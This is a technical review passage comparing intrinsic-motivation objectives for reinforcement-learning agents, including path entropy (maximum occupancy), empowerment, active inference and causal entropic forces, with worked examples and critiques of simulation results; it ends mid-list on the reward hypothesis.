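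The paper presents this as a basic form of altruism, in which the agent gives up some of its own freedom of action to give the pet more room. We can calculate the agent's gain and loss from the rules of the simulation. The pet's moves have an average entropy of 1.95 nats per step when the fence is open and 1.67 when it is closed, so at β = 1 the agent gains 0.28 nats per step from an open fence. The agent directly loses entropy only in the lever's corner, where it gives up one of its five actions, a loss of at most ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22 nats per visit.

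"Altruism" is a misleading word here because the pet in this model has no interests for the agent to take into account. The pet affects the agent's objective only as a source of unpredictable states, and a ball that rolled about at random would give the agent the same reason to open the fence. A pet that always walked straight to its food bowl would be worse off, because its next position would be certain and the agent would gain no transition entropy by letting it out. If fright made the pet dart about unpredictably, the agent would prefer it frightened. The agent seeks unpredictable surroundings, which helps others only if being unpredictable happens to be good for them.

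### The noisy TV and the grand roulette

Seeking unpredictable outcomes resembles a well-known failure of artificial curiosity, the noisy-TV problem. Many curious agents earn a reward when they fail to predict what they observe. This works well if the errors come from ignorance, because the agent learns and moves on. But a screen of random static remains unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the reward never runs out. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the mistake as confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. A common remedy is to reward improvement in prediction rather than prediction error. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a reward of this kind in a 30-by-30 grid where half the cells display learnable images and the other half random ones.

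A MOP agent with a positive β doesn't confuse the two kinds of uncertainty. It may value the static even when it knows the exact probabilities, so further learning won't stop it from watching. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that some combinations of β and horizon would leave the agent stuck in front of the TV, and add that people also prefer noisy TVs under certain conditions.

Viteri and colleagues separate learning from noise using the example of a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The machine also has a display that shows random digits and colours generated by a known rule. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine to find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but this turns off the display. At every discount factor, an agent rewarded for surprising observations skips the inspection, even though it has the right model of the display, while an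 agent rewarded for gaining information about the machine inspects it.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues associate the noisy TV with theories of information gain, assuming the viewer doesn't know there is nothing to learn. They concede that MOP has a different paradox, the grand roulette. A gambler finds a roulette wheel with a huge number of possible bets and plays forever, because the game generates endless different sequences of actions and states.

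The gambler would still be drawn to the table if β were zero. Choosing evenly among a million different bets yields 13.8 nats per spin, while the outcome on an ordinary wheel with 37 pockets adds at most 3.6 nats at β = 1. Most of the attraction therefore comes from the number of available actions, which counts two bets that differ by a cent as different. A far-sighted gambler would stop to eat, just as the agent leaves the noisy room for food, but would then return. Moreno-Bote and colleagues say that such paradoxes may never occur in practice but indicate what each theory predicts in extreme conditions.

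### Path entropy and coverage

The earlier gridworld showed that path entropy does not measure coverage. Even in a very simple world without noise, an agent that maximises path entropy may visit states unevenly.

Suppose that every action leads with certainty to a different neighbouring state, that all moves are reversible and that no state is terminal. Transition entropy is then zero, and β makes no difference. As the discount factor approaches 1, the MOP equation turns into

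$$\lambda\psi_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\psi_j, \qquad \pi(j|i) = \frac{A_{ij}}{\lambda}\frac{\psi_j}{\psi_i},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent can step from state $i$ to state $j$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\lambda$ is the factor by which the number of possible paths grows with each extra step, and $\psi_i$ measures how many long paths start from state $i$ compared with other states.

Physicists call this policy the maximal-entropy random walk. *Localization of maximal entropy random walk* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2008) contrasts it with an ordinary random walk, which picks each neighbour with equal probability and so maximises the entropy of each step's choice. The maximal-entropy walk makes all paths of the same length between the same two endpoints equally probable, and its entropy per step, $\ln\lambda$, is the highest possible. In the long run, it spends a fraction $\psi_i^2$ of its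 time in state $i$, with $\psi$ scaled so that the squares sum to one.

Take a line of five cells on which the agent must step to an adjacent cell each time. Here $\psi_i$ is proportional to $\sin(i\pi/6)$, and $\lambda$ is $\sqrt3$. From the second cell, the agent steps towards the middle with probability 2/3 and towards the end with probability 1/3, because the end cell allows only one move. The following table compares this policy with two others, with entropies in nats:

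| What the policy maximises | Share of time in cells 1 to 5 | Action entropy per step | State-visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy | 8.3, 25, 33.3, 25, 8.3% | 0.549 | 1.474 |
| Entropy of state-action pairs | 12.5, 25, 25, 25, 12.5% | 0.520 | 1.560 |
| State-visitation entropy | 16.7, 25, 16.7, 25, 16.7% | 0.434 | 1.589 |

Coverage is even when the agent spends 20% of its time in each cell. No policy can achieve this if the agent has to move at every step, because it then spends half its time in cells 2 and 4 combined. If it may also stay where it is, even coverage is possible, but the path-entropy maximiser still spends 33.3% of its time in the middle cell and 8.3% at each end. In the second row of the table, the agent chooses its direction by coin toss at every cell with two neighbours. This covers the line more evenly than maximising path entropy does.

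### How the walk becomes confined

In larger worlds, the preference for states with many options can become extreme. Burda and colleagues removed a few links at random from a 40-by-40 grid whose opposite edges were joined. This changes the ordinary random walk only a little, since it spends three-quarters as much time in a cell that has lost one of its four links as in an intact cell. When very few cells were damaged, the maximal-entropy walk also avoided them. With more damage, it concentrated in a single, nearly circular region with no missing links.

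This happens because small differences compound over a long path. If the number of paths grows by a factor of 4 per step in one region and 3.95 in another, then after 1,000 steps the first region has about 290,000 times as many. An agent that weighs all long paths equally will therefore spend nearly all its time in the first region. Burda and colleagues argue that this happens with any fraction of missing links, provided the grid is large enough. As the grid gets wider, the radius of the favoured region grows only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the width. On a ladder with 500 rung positions and a tenth of the rungs missing, the longest intact stretch is, by their estimate, about 37 rungs, or 7% of the ladder. *Maximal entropy random walks and central Markov chains* (2025) relates the effect to Anderson localisation, in which disorder traps a quantum particle.

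The walk may take a long time to find the best region, settling first in a moderately large intact area and eventually moving to a larger one. The damaged cells in between slow it by offering fewer paths, without any wall or energy penalty, and Burda and colleagues call this an entropy barrier. *Maximal entropy random walk in community finding* (2012) notes that the walk is also very slow to move between two identical connected regions. In *The various facets of random walk entropy* (Burda, Duda and colleagues, 2010), cells with fewer links than average act as if they repelled the walker.

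The MOP agent in the four rooms visited the whole arena, but the rooms were the same size and the agent's horizon was only about 100 steps. Under the random-walk theory, an agent with a much longer horizon and no need for food could spend most of its time in whichever area had the fewest obstructions.

### State-visitation entropy as the objective

A designer who wants coverage can maximise it directly. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the objective is

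$$\max_\pi\;\Big[-\sum_s d_\pi(s)\ln d_\pi(s)\Big].$$

This amounts to giving the agent a reward of $-\ln d_\pi(s)$ for visiting a state, so rarer states give higher rewards. But the reward changes whenever the agent's policy does. Suppose an agent has spent all its time in one of two rooms. The other room now gives the higher reward, so the agent moves there, which makes the first room the rarer one. If it recalculates its policy from scratch each time, it can alternate between the rooms indefinitely without finding the policy that divides its time evenly.

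The 2018 algorithm by Hazan's group avoids this by mixing policies. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current reward and adds it to a collection, and the agent's behaviour is a weighted mixture of the collection. The group proved that the mixture approaches the best possible coverage after a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the algorithm must store every policy and repeatedly estimate how often the mixture visits each state.

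Adamczyk and Kamoski's algorithm, EVE, avoids both. It uses an eigenvector equation like the one for the maximal-entropy walk, except that the reward depends on the eigenvectors. EVE solves for the reward and eigenvectors together by repeatedly updating one number for each state-action pair. The update balances a soft maximum over the pairs that can follow against a soft minimum over the pairs that can come before. At first, the solution includes a penalty for departing from a default policy. EVE removes the penalty's effect by making each solution the default for the next round, until the two agree.

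EVE maximises the entropy of state-action pairs, so on the line of five cells its target would be the coin-toss policy. The group tested it on a small grid where stepping off a cliff returned the agent to the start. EVE came close to the maximum entropy. It needed fewer updates than the Hazan algorithm and several others, and its final coverage was more even than theirs. EVE was given all the transitions in advance, and no action had a random outcome, so the test doesn't show how well it would work for a robot that has to learn about its world.

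With camera images, an agent almost never sees the same state twice, so counting visits is useless. Programs instead convert each image into a short list of numbers and measure its distance from the lists for the most similar images seen before. A large distance means that the agent is in a rarely visited region. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) distinguishes methods that learn this conversion from ones that use a fixed random network. RE3, which uses a fixed random network, needs no additional training, and *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) describes its exploration as competitive. When a team of agents as a whole sees more varied states, it is also hard to determine how much each member contributed.

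Objectives that reward coverage are also vulnerable to noise, because a random signal multiplies the number of distinct states. Adamczyk and Kamoski acknowledge that their objective is poorly suited to noisy TVs. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured the effect for a related reward, a novelty bonus, in a gridworld where a noisy TV raised the number of states to 371. The agent with the bonus covered 91% of the states, compared with 36% for a goal-seeking agent, but it spent two to four times as long in the room with the TV, so part of its higher coverage came from the TV's random signal. The noise reduced its success at the task by about 11% and the goal-seeking agent's by about 8%.

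Even perfect coverage doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything. In a three-state example by Viteri and colleagues, one opening action would reveal an unknown fact about the environment, but every policy that maximises visitation entropy instead moves to a random state that reveals nothing and stays there. Visitation entropy averages over all possible runs, so an agent can score well by choosing one state at random and never leaving it.

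### Lowering surprise, and choosing a direction

SMiRL, a method that Berseth and colleagues published in 2021, reverses the objective. The agent keeps a running estimate $p_\theta$ of how often each state has occurred during the episode and receives a reward of

$$r = \ln p_\theta(s_{t+1}),$$

which is minus the surprise of the new state and therefore higher for familiar states. The estimate $p_\theta$ is part of the agent's state, so the agent can plan to make a situation familiar and then keep it that way.

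An agent that seeks predictable surroundings can succeed by doing nothing if little changes around it, a failure researchers call the dark-room problem. But where things change by themselves, the agent has to act to keep its surroundings predictable. In Tetris, the blocks keep falling, and clearing rows keeps the board in a familiar condition.

Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, tested both directions in worlds they chose to favour one or the other. They trained one agent to minimise surprise and another to maximise it, and neither received a reward for the task:

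| World | Minimising surprise | Maximising surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Static maze with a goal | Stands still | Finds the goal |
| Large field of moving butterflies | Catches them | Avoids them |
| Atari's *Freeway*, from images | Scores zero | Makes good progress |

The butterflies move at random, so catching them makes the field more predictable. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent learned to survive to the end of the episode, and minimising surprise was a better training signal than the game's reward for clearing rows.

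Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses its own direction. Before each episode, a simple learning rule decides whether the agent will be rewarded for raising or lowering surprise. The rule favours the direction that has produced the larger value of

$$f = \frac{|H-H_{\text{random}}|}{H_{\text{random}}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states in the episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ is the average entropy for an agent that acts at random. If random behaviour gives an entropy of 10, for example, an agent that raises it to 15 gets a score of 0.5 and one that lowers it to 8 gets 0.2. The reasoning is that a large difference in either direction demonstrates control over the environment.

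The adaptive agent learned to raise surprise in the maze and to lower it in Tetris and the large butterfly field, where it caught more than half the butterflies. On Atari's *Freeway*, it did slightly better than the agent that only maximised surprise. But it could also learn the wrong direction for the task. In a small field, even a random agent catches most of the butterflies, so the adaptive agent had at least as much to gain by avoiding them, and it settled on raising surprise. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the agent earned high rewards in all the purpose-built worlds. In three of the five games in a simplified Atari set, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so raising or lowering entropy was a poor guide to playing well.

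These results are evidence against always maximising or always minimising state-visitation entropy, and they suggest that even being free to choose between the two isn't always enough. They don't test MOP directly, because none of the agents maximised path entropy. With a positive β, a MOP agent would have a reason to leave the butterflies alone, since they, like the pet, add transition entropy as long as they move freely. In Tetris, it could learn to survive without a preference for familiar boards, because losing is a terminal state and the agent would have to keep clearing rows to go on making choices.

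## Comparison with empowerment, active inference and causal entropic forces

Empowerment, active inference and causal entropic forces are the closest to path entropy among the other objectives proposed for behaviour without an external reward. Moreno-Bote's group argues that all three explain varied behaviour less well than the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) does.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how far an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. For sequences of $n$ actions $A^n$ starting in state $s$, it is

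$$C(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}\,|\,s) = \max_{p(a^n)}\big[H(S_{t+n}|s)-H(S_{t+n}|s,A^n)\big].$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state $n$ steps later. It is large if the agent can reach many different states and each sequence of actions has a predictable result.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly $n$ steps. Two commands that lead to two different cells give 0.693 nats. If each command has the opposite effect one time in ten, empowerment drops to 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The four commands in the sealed cell of the earlier gridworld give zero, because they all lead to the same place. Adding a copy of a harmless action therefore leaves empowerment unchanged, although it made a MOP agent avoid death far more strongly.

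In the usual version, the agent calculates $C$ for every state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. It uses the distribution $p(a^n)$ only to calculate $C$ and doesn't draw its actions from it. Such an agent should seek places from which it can reliably get to many others, such as the middle of a room. It should also favour unstable positions, such as a pole balanced upright, because small pushes in different directions then have very different consequences. The same pushes have much less effect when the pole hangs down.

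### Active inference

Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. It builds on the free energy principle, according to which living things act to stay in the states characteristic of them, such as a body temperature near 37 °C, and so avoid surprising observations. The modeller describes these states by a preferred distribution $q$. The agent then favours plans with a low expected free energy, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, write as

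$$G(u) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x|u)\,\|\,q(x)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y|x)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}-\text{novelty}.$$

Here $u$ is a plan (a fixed sequence of actions), $x$ is the resulting sequence of states and $Y$ is the observations. Risk is the distance between the states the agent expects and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is high when observations are a poor guide to the true state. Novelty is the information the agent expects to gain about how its world works, and it is zero if the agent already knows this.

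An agent that minimises $G$ should go where conditions suit it and where it can see clearly. If it observes its state perfectly and knows the environment, only risk remains. For a single step,

$$\text{risk} = -H(S'|s,a)-\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(s')\big].$$

The agent then values transition entropy with a weight of one and receives a reward of $\ln q(s')$ for each state it enters. Its objective contains no action entropy.

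### Causal entropic forces

In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could result from a force that pushes a system towards states with more possible futures:

$$F(x_0) = T_c\,\nabla S_c(x,\tau)\Big|_{x=x_0}.$$

$S_c(x,\tau)$ is the entropy of the system's possible paths over the next $\tau$ units of time, starting from $x$, and the constant $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. The examples included a particle in a box, a balancing pole, a tool puzzle and a cooperation task. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the results as apparently intelligent and applies the idea to groups of moving agents.

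Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the causal entropic force should be zero in these examples. Suppose time advances in small steps and random noise disturbs the system equally everywhere. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. With one-dimensional Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, each step contributes $1.419+\ln\sigma$, wherever the system is. The total is the same for every starting point, so its gradient, and therefore the force, is zero.

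Kappen considered several ways around this problem. Absorbing walls would make the entropy depend on position, but then the walls would produce all the behaviour, and the original paper used elastic walls, which only reflect the paths. Hidden variables might explain the tool puzzle and the cooperation task, but not the particle or the pole. In continuous time, path entropy diverges. It can be replaced by an entropy relative to a reference process, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify one. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, objected that a simpler thermodynamic model had yielded the main relations a decade earlier.

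Kappen's argument also applies to MOP with β = 0. If all states offer the same number of actions and none is terminal, the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. In the group's simulations, death and walls that remove actions play the same role as Kappen's absorbing walls.

The entropy of the final state, unlike that of the whole path, can depend on the starting point even when the noise doesn't. Suppose a disturbance to an upright pole doubles at each step, while a disturbance to a hanging pole halves. If each step adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the state after two steps is $5\sigma^2$ for the upright pole and $1.25\sigma^2$ for the hanging one. The upright pole's final state has 0.693 nats more entropy, although the path entropies are equal.

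Moreno-Bote and colleagues interpret causal entropic forces as maximising final-state entropy and describe this as keeping a single term of their path-entropy sum. But the last term in that sum is the uncertainty about the final step given the preceding state, which is equal for both poles. The entropy of the final state given only the starting state is not a term in the sum.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) connects the idea to empowerment instead. In its "kicked" version, the agent controls only the first action, and variability it can't control doesn't count. The agent seeks states where one push has a large effect on what follows.

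### The additivity argument

Moreno-Bote's group prefers entropy to mutual information partly because path entropy is additive over steps, which makes a Bellman equation possible. The mutual information between a path of actions and a path of states generally isn't additive.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent has only one possible first action, which takes it left or right with equal probability. On the left, it tosses a coin to choose between two actions. On the right, only a third action is available. Suppose each of these three actions leads to a different final state. The path entropy is 0.693 for the random first transition plus an average of 0.347 for the second choice, or 1.040 in total. The mutual information between the full sequences of actions and states is also 1.040, but the per-step mutual information adds up to only 0.347.

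The missing 0.693 nats arise because the second action reveals which side the agent is on. The agent chose that action in response to its side, which its actions had not determined, so this information flows from the environment to the agent.

A measure of control should arguably leave this information out, and directed information does. It counts only what actions contribute to later states, and in a Markov decision process it is a sum of per-step terms $I(A;S'|s)$. In *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value in Markov Decision Processes*, Tiomkin and Tishby (2017) derived Bellman-type equations for directed information, including one for the information flow from agent to environment. They suggest that an agent could maximise this flow to stay ready for any possible target. The objection about additivity therefore applies to the original form of empowerment but not to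 every objective based on control.

Even where the contrast holds, it is weak evidence about animals. An additive objective is easier for a modeller to solve, and an agent that follows one has no reason to abandon its plan halfway through. But ordinary reward is also additive, as is expected free energy in the form the group uses, so additivity doesn't favour MOP over either. An animal might also follow a rule of thumb, such as keeping several escape routes open, that approximates a non-additive objective without solving it.

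The best case for convenience is that a brain that learns from experience needs a signal it can use at each moment, and an additive objective provides one. This is a reason to expect some additive quantity in the brain, but not entropy in particular.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues go further and claim that additivity is equivalent to assuming that all moments are alike. The two are not equivalent, because a reward that doubles every Sunday is also additive.

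### Negative β

The group's formula can approximate empowerment if the transition weight $\beta$ is negative, which rewards the agent for varied actions and predictable outcomes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the reward at each step is $H(A|s)-H(S'|s,a)$. The one-step mutual information used in empowerment is $H(S'|s)-H(S'|s,a)$, so the approximation replaces the entropy of outcomes, $H(S'|s)$, with the entropy of actions, $H(A|s)$.

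The following table gives the values of a single step, in nats, for an agent that chooses evenly among its commands. The last column assumes perfect observation and equal preferences for all states, and omits the constant that these preferences add:

| Situation | MOP, β = 0 | MOP, β = 1 | Formula with β = −1 | One-step empowerment | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four commands, none with any effect | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
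| Two commands, two separate outcomes | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The same, with 10% errors | 0.693 | 1.018 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Nine commands, nine random outcomes | 2.197 | 4.394 | 0 | 0 | 2.197 |

The approximation is exact in the last three rows and fails in the first, where different commands have the same effect. It also fails if there are more random outcomes than commands. With two commands and nine random outcomes, it gives −1.504, while empowerment is zero. A MOP agent with β = −1 could then prefer death, which has a value of zero, to life in a noisy place. Empowerment never creates this incentive because it can't be negative.

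Looking only one step ahead is a further simplification, because a long path can offer many choices and still end in one of a few states. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer calls a negative β a departure from the spirit of MOP. The original definition also excludes it, because β must be zero or positive.

### Comparisons with full observation

Moreno-Bote's group has run all the direct comparisons of MOP with rival theories, using its own implementations. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) tested the three theories on a cartpole and in a grid world, where the agents could observe everything. The MOP agent moved in varied ways, while the other two kept to a small range of states and actions. The group's 2024 paper describes the experiments in more detail.

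In the four-room world, the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead. It alternated between the middle of a room and the food, going to eat when its energy was low. On the cartpole, it planned three actions, each held for ten time steps, and kept the pole close to upright. Errors in estimating empowerment caused the small variations in its behaviour, and a more accurate estimate made the behaviour even more regular.

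For active inference, the group minimised expected free energy over the next 200 steps and proved that the optimal policy is deterministic. The argument is the same as for an ordinary reward maximiser, because the objective contains no action entropy. At the last step, the agent can't do better than always taking the action with the lowest expected free energy. With that choice fixed, the same reasoning applies to each earlier step in turn, so the agent can act randomly only when actions tie exactly.

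If the environment is deterministic too, transition entropy is zero and each step adds $-\ln q(s')$ to the expected free energy. Minimising expected free energy with discounting is then the same as maximising a discounted reward of $\ln q(s')$. If the agent prefers all living states equally and death much less, it maximises survival. In the four rooms, the group gave the food location a slightly higher preference than the rest, and the agent settled there because it always takes the best action, however small the advantage.

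These results follow largely from how the agents choose actions. MOP was the only one of the three whose objective rewarded a random policy, and each of the other two took the best action by its own criterion. An empowerment agent that used a softmax over the values of the next states would also have varied its behaviour. The experiments do show that seeking control or preferred states doesn't by itself produce variety.

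### Kiefer's replies

Kiefer, who works at VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference, replied with theoretical arguments rather than new experiments. Kiefer first argues that full observation eliminates the ambiguity term. Active inference is meant for agents that have to infer hidden facts about their surroundings, and these tests had no hidden facts. Kiefer also points out that the group set β to zero by default, so its agents maximised only action entropy.

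The second reply concerns the proof. Kiefer argues that a full treatment would infer a distribution over plans, $Q$, and would maximise its entropy as well. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* gives the resulting objective, the generalised free energy:

$$F[Q] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[G(u)\big]-H(Q).$$

The distribution that minimises it is a softmax, with $Q(u)$ proportional to $e^{-G(u)}$. If two plans differ in $G$ by 0.1, an agent choosing between them picks the one with lower $G$ 52% of the time and the other 48%, whereas the agent in the group's proof would always pick the one with lower $G$.

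Nuijten and colleagues support this reply. They add suitable priors to the agent's model and derive a softmax over plans from a single inference objective, with extra terms for the prior probability of each plan and a penalty for changing beliefs. Their method yields both plans, which fix every action in advance, and policies, which can respond to what happens. In a maze with random transitions, the policies did better than methods based on fixed plans.

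Accepting Kiefer's second reply brings active inference very close to MOP. In a deterministic, fully observed world, minimising the generalised free energy means maximising entropy plus a reward of $\ln q(s')$, which is the maximum-entropy objective at a temperature of 1. Suppose that all living states have the same preference $q_{\text{alive}}$, that death has a lower one, $q_{\text{dead}}$, and that a dead agent has only one action. Apart from a constant, and with the same discounting, the agent then receives its action entropy plus

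$$r = \ln\frac{q_{\text{alive}}}{q_{\text{dead}}}$$

for each step of life. This is the agent with a survival reward and an entropy bonus that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left out of their comparisons. MOP with β = 0 is the case $r = 0$, in which death is no less preferred than life and costs the agent only its future choices.

Kiefer's related claim that empowerment also maximises policy entropy needs a correction. The paper's formula, $H(\text{plans})-H(\text{outcomes}\,|\,\text{plans})$, mixes terms from two different identities for mutual information. It is the β = −1 approximation from the table, extended to whole plans, and it gives 1.386 instead of zero for four commands that do nothing. The correct formula subtracts $H(\text{plans}\,|\,\text{outcomes})$ instead, so it rewards varied plans only to the extent that an observer could infer the agent's plan from the outcome.

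### Two uncertain food sources

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote answered the first reply with a test on the five-by-five grid described earlier, where the agent can check a food source only by standing on it. The two sources are in opposite corners, eight steps apart. In the main version, a full source empties with probability 0.2 at each step, and an empty one refills with the same probability. The agent can store 30 units of energy, uses one per step and gains 15 from a meal.

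The active-inference agent chose actions by a softmax of $-dG$, with an inverse temperature $d$ set by the modeller. Raising $d$ made it live longer but explore less. At $d = 0.5$, it survived for 539 steps on average and regularly visited both sources. At $d = 10$, it survived for 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on a single source, and the entropy of its location fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, out of a possible 3.2.

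At $d = 0.8$, the active-inference agent had a policy entropy similar to the MOP agent's and a comparable lifespan. The MOP agent still travelled between the two sources more often, 13.3 times per thousand steps compared with 3.8, and the active-inference agent did not reach the MOP agent's rate at any $d$ tested. The MOP agent stood on a source 26% of the time and was at least two steps from the nearest one 42% of the time, compared with 41% and 22% for the active-inference agent.

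This is the group's best evidence that the theories differ in more than the amount of randomness, since both agents were about equally random in their individual choices. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that MOP achieves both exploration and survival, while active inference trades one for the other. MOP did combine the two better, but its lifespan was close to the short end of the active-inference range, and a cautious active-inference agent lived several times longer.

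The active-inference agent keeps to one food source because of how its formula scores each step. By the paper's equations, a step on a source it has just checked scores about 1.19 nats better than a step elsewhere, before counting any benefit from the food. Of this, 0.69 comes from the clear observation and 0.50 from transition entropy, because the agent can't be sure of its next meal. A trip to the other corner includes seven steps without this advantage.

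The MOP agent had β = 0, so it gained nothing from uncertain meals. With β = 1, it would gain the same 0.50 nats per step from standing on a source, so it would probably travel less. The comparison therefore doesn't show how MOP would behave with equal weights on action and transition entropy, which the group's review calls the natural choice.

The test also addresses only part of Kiefer's second reply. The softmax made the active-inference agent's actions random, but the agent's calculation of future costs didn't count future policy entropy as a benefit, so the agent was using a form of Boltzmann exploration. The generalised free energy would count that entropy as a benefit, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote didn't test that version.

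They also had to choose a cost for dying. The agent's stated preference for death was $10^{-6}$, which implies a cost of 1,382. At that cost the agent was long-lived but nearly deterministic, and at a cost of zero it could prefer to starve. They used a cost of 100, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37. This choice made the agent more adventurous than its stated preferences implied, so it doesn't explain MOP's lead in trips, but it probably shortened the agent's life.

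The empowerment agent was at a greater disadvantage because it could plan only five steps ahead, too few to get from one source to the other, while the other two agents had an effective horizon of about 100 steps. With five actions, a five-step horizon gives 3,125 action sequences to evaluate in each state, and a ten-step horizon would give 9.8 million. The agent stayed near one source, but a longer horizon might have changed that.

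These results come from a 25-cell grid with one arrangement of food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote report similar results for other energy and refill settings, but they expect an active-inference agent to explore broadly if uncertainty is spread over many parts of its world. The only unknowns in their grid are at the two food sources, so an agent that seeks clear observations gains little by going elsewhere.

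### Variants of one principle

Kiefer concludes that empowerment, active inference and MOP are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation. Empowerment maximises the variety of outcomes, provided that the agent controls them. Active inference keeps states varied, provided that they fit the agent's model of itself. In MOP, the constraint is implicit in the separation between an agent that can act and its environment, as Kiefer shows in an argument about death.

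Other researchers have proposed similar unifications, usually centred on their own theory. Moreno-Bote and colleagues derive the rival theories from path entropy by changing its weights and adding a reward. Tiomkin and colleagues say their version of empowerment generalises earlier accounts of intrinsic motivation. Friston and colleagues, whom Kiefer quotes, treat empowerment as active inference without risk. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) interprets expected free energy as a constrained form of maximum mutual information. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) keeps active inference's methods for forming beliefs and choosing actions but combines them with other motivations, including empowerment.

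The mathematical connections between these theories are real and help researchers transfer methods from one to another. As a claim about behaviour, however, "constrained entropy maximisation" excludes very little. Soft actor-critic with a tuned temperature maximises reward subject to a minimum entropy, and we can swap the objective and the constraint to maximise entropy subject to a minimum reward. If that minimum is the highest reward the agent can obtain, the result is an ordinary reward maximiser that varies its actions only when it can do so without reducing its reward. Reward maximisation, the theory that MOP is supposed to replace, is therefore also a form of constrained entropy maximisation.

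The predictions come from the constraints, which differ sharply. A room where commands have random effects would attract a MOP agent with a positive β, because its objective rewards transition entropy. An empowerment agent should leave the room, because it has no control there. An active-inference agent's response depends on what it prefers and how well it can observe. Several levers that all do the same thing would attract a MOP agent but make no difference to an empowerment agent. An experimenter could test this by offering an animal such levers, but would first have to decide whether pressing each one counts as a separate action.

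## Whether entropy can be the overarching objective of animals and people

In their January 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues extend their claim beyond simulated agents and propose that maximising action-state path entropy is the overarching objective of natural behaviour. They place drives and goals below this objective in a hierarchy. A drive, such as thirst, is a temporary need that serves the objective. A goal is a plan for satisfying a drive, such as walking to one of two nearby wells. Once the animal has drunk, the goal and the drive disappear, but the objective stays the same for life. The paths can also be sequences of neural activity, so thinking counts as well as moving.

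### Which goal chooses the goals

The review argues for a single objective by pointing to an infinite regress. Suppose an animal has separate reward functions for food, water and rest, each active only some of the time. Something has to determine which one is active. If a higher-level reward function does this, something else has to determine when that function is active, and so on. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head who would need another little man in his own head. A permanent objective ends the regress because nothing has to switch it on.

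But any permanent objective would satisfy the regress argument. Suppose an animal receives a reward of 1 for each step it survives, with a discount factor of 0.99. It has enough food for 20 steps and enough water for five. A well is four steps away in one direction, and food is four steps away in the other. If the animal goes for the food first, it dies of thirst with a total discounted reward of 4.9. If it drinks first, it can still reach the food, and a long life is worth up to 100. The animal therefore seeks water first and food later, although its reward function never changes. The review names survival as another possible overarching objective, so the regress argument gives no reason to prefer entropy.

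The regress could also end in a fixed rule, such as acting on the most urgent need, with no objective at the top. Natural selection could have built that rule into the brain. In drive theory, which the review presents as an alternative, needs compete in roughly this way.

The review also criticises reward theories for not specifying the reward. The designer of a dishwashing robot has to decide how much speed, breakages, energy and noise matter. Working out an animal's reward function from its behaviour is generally intractable. Path entropy has the advantage of needing no such weights, but the modeller still has to choose the available actions, the terminal states and the horizon, and these choices affected the simulated agents as much as a reward function would.

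### Whether reward is enough

The opposite hierarchy puts reward at the top and treats curiosity as a way to obtain more of it. In 2021 David Silver and colleagues proposed that reward is enough, meaning that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving reward maximisation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from the computer scientist Richard Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

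Neither claim predicts much about an animal until someone specifies the reward. If the reward is 1 for whatever the animal actually does in each state and 0 for anything else, any deterministic behaviour is optimal. The reward hypothesis does, however, have a precise mathematical counterpart. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Four of their axioms come from expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty:

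- Completeness: the agent can compare any two distributions.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
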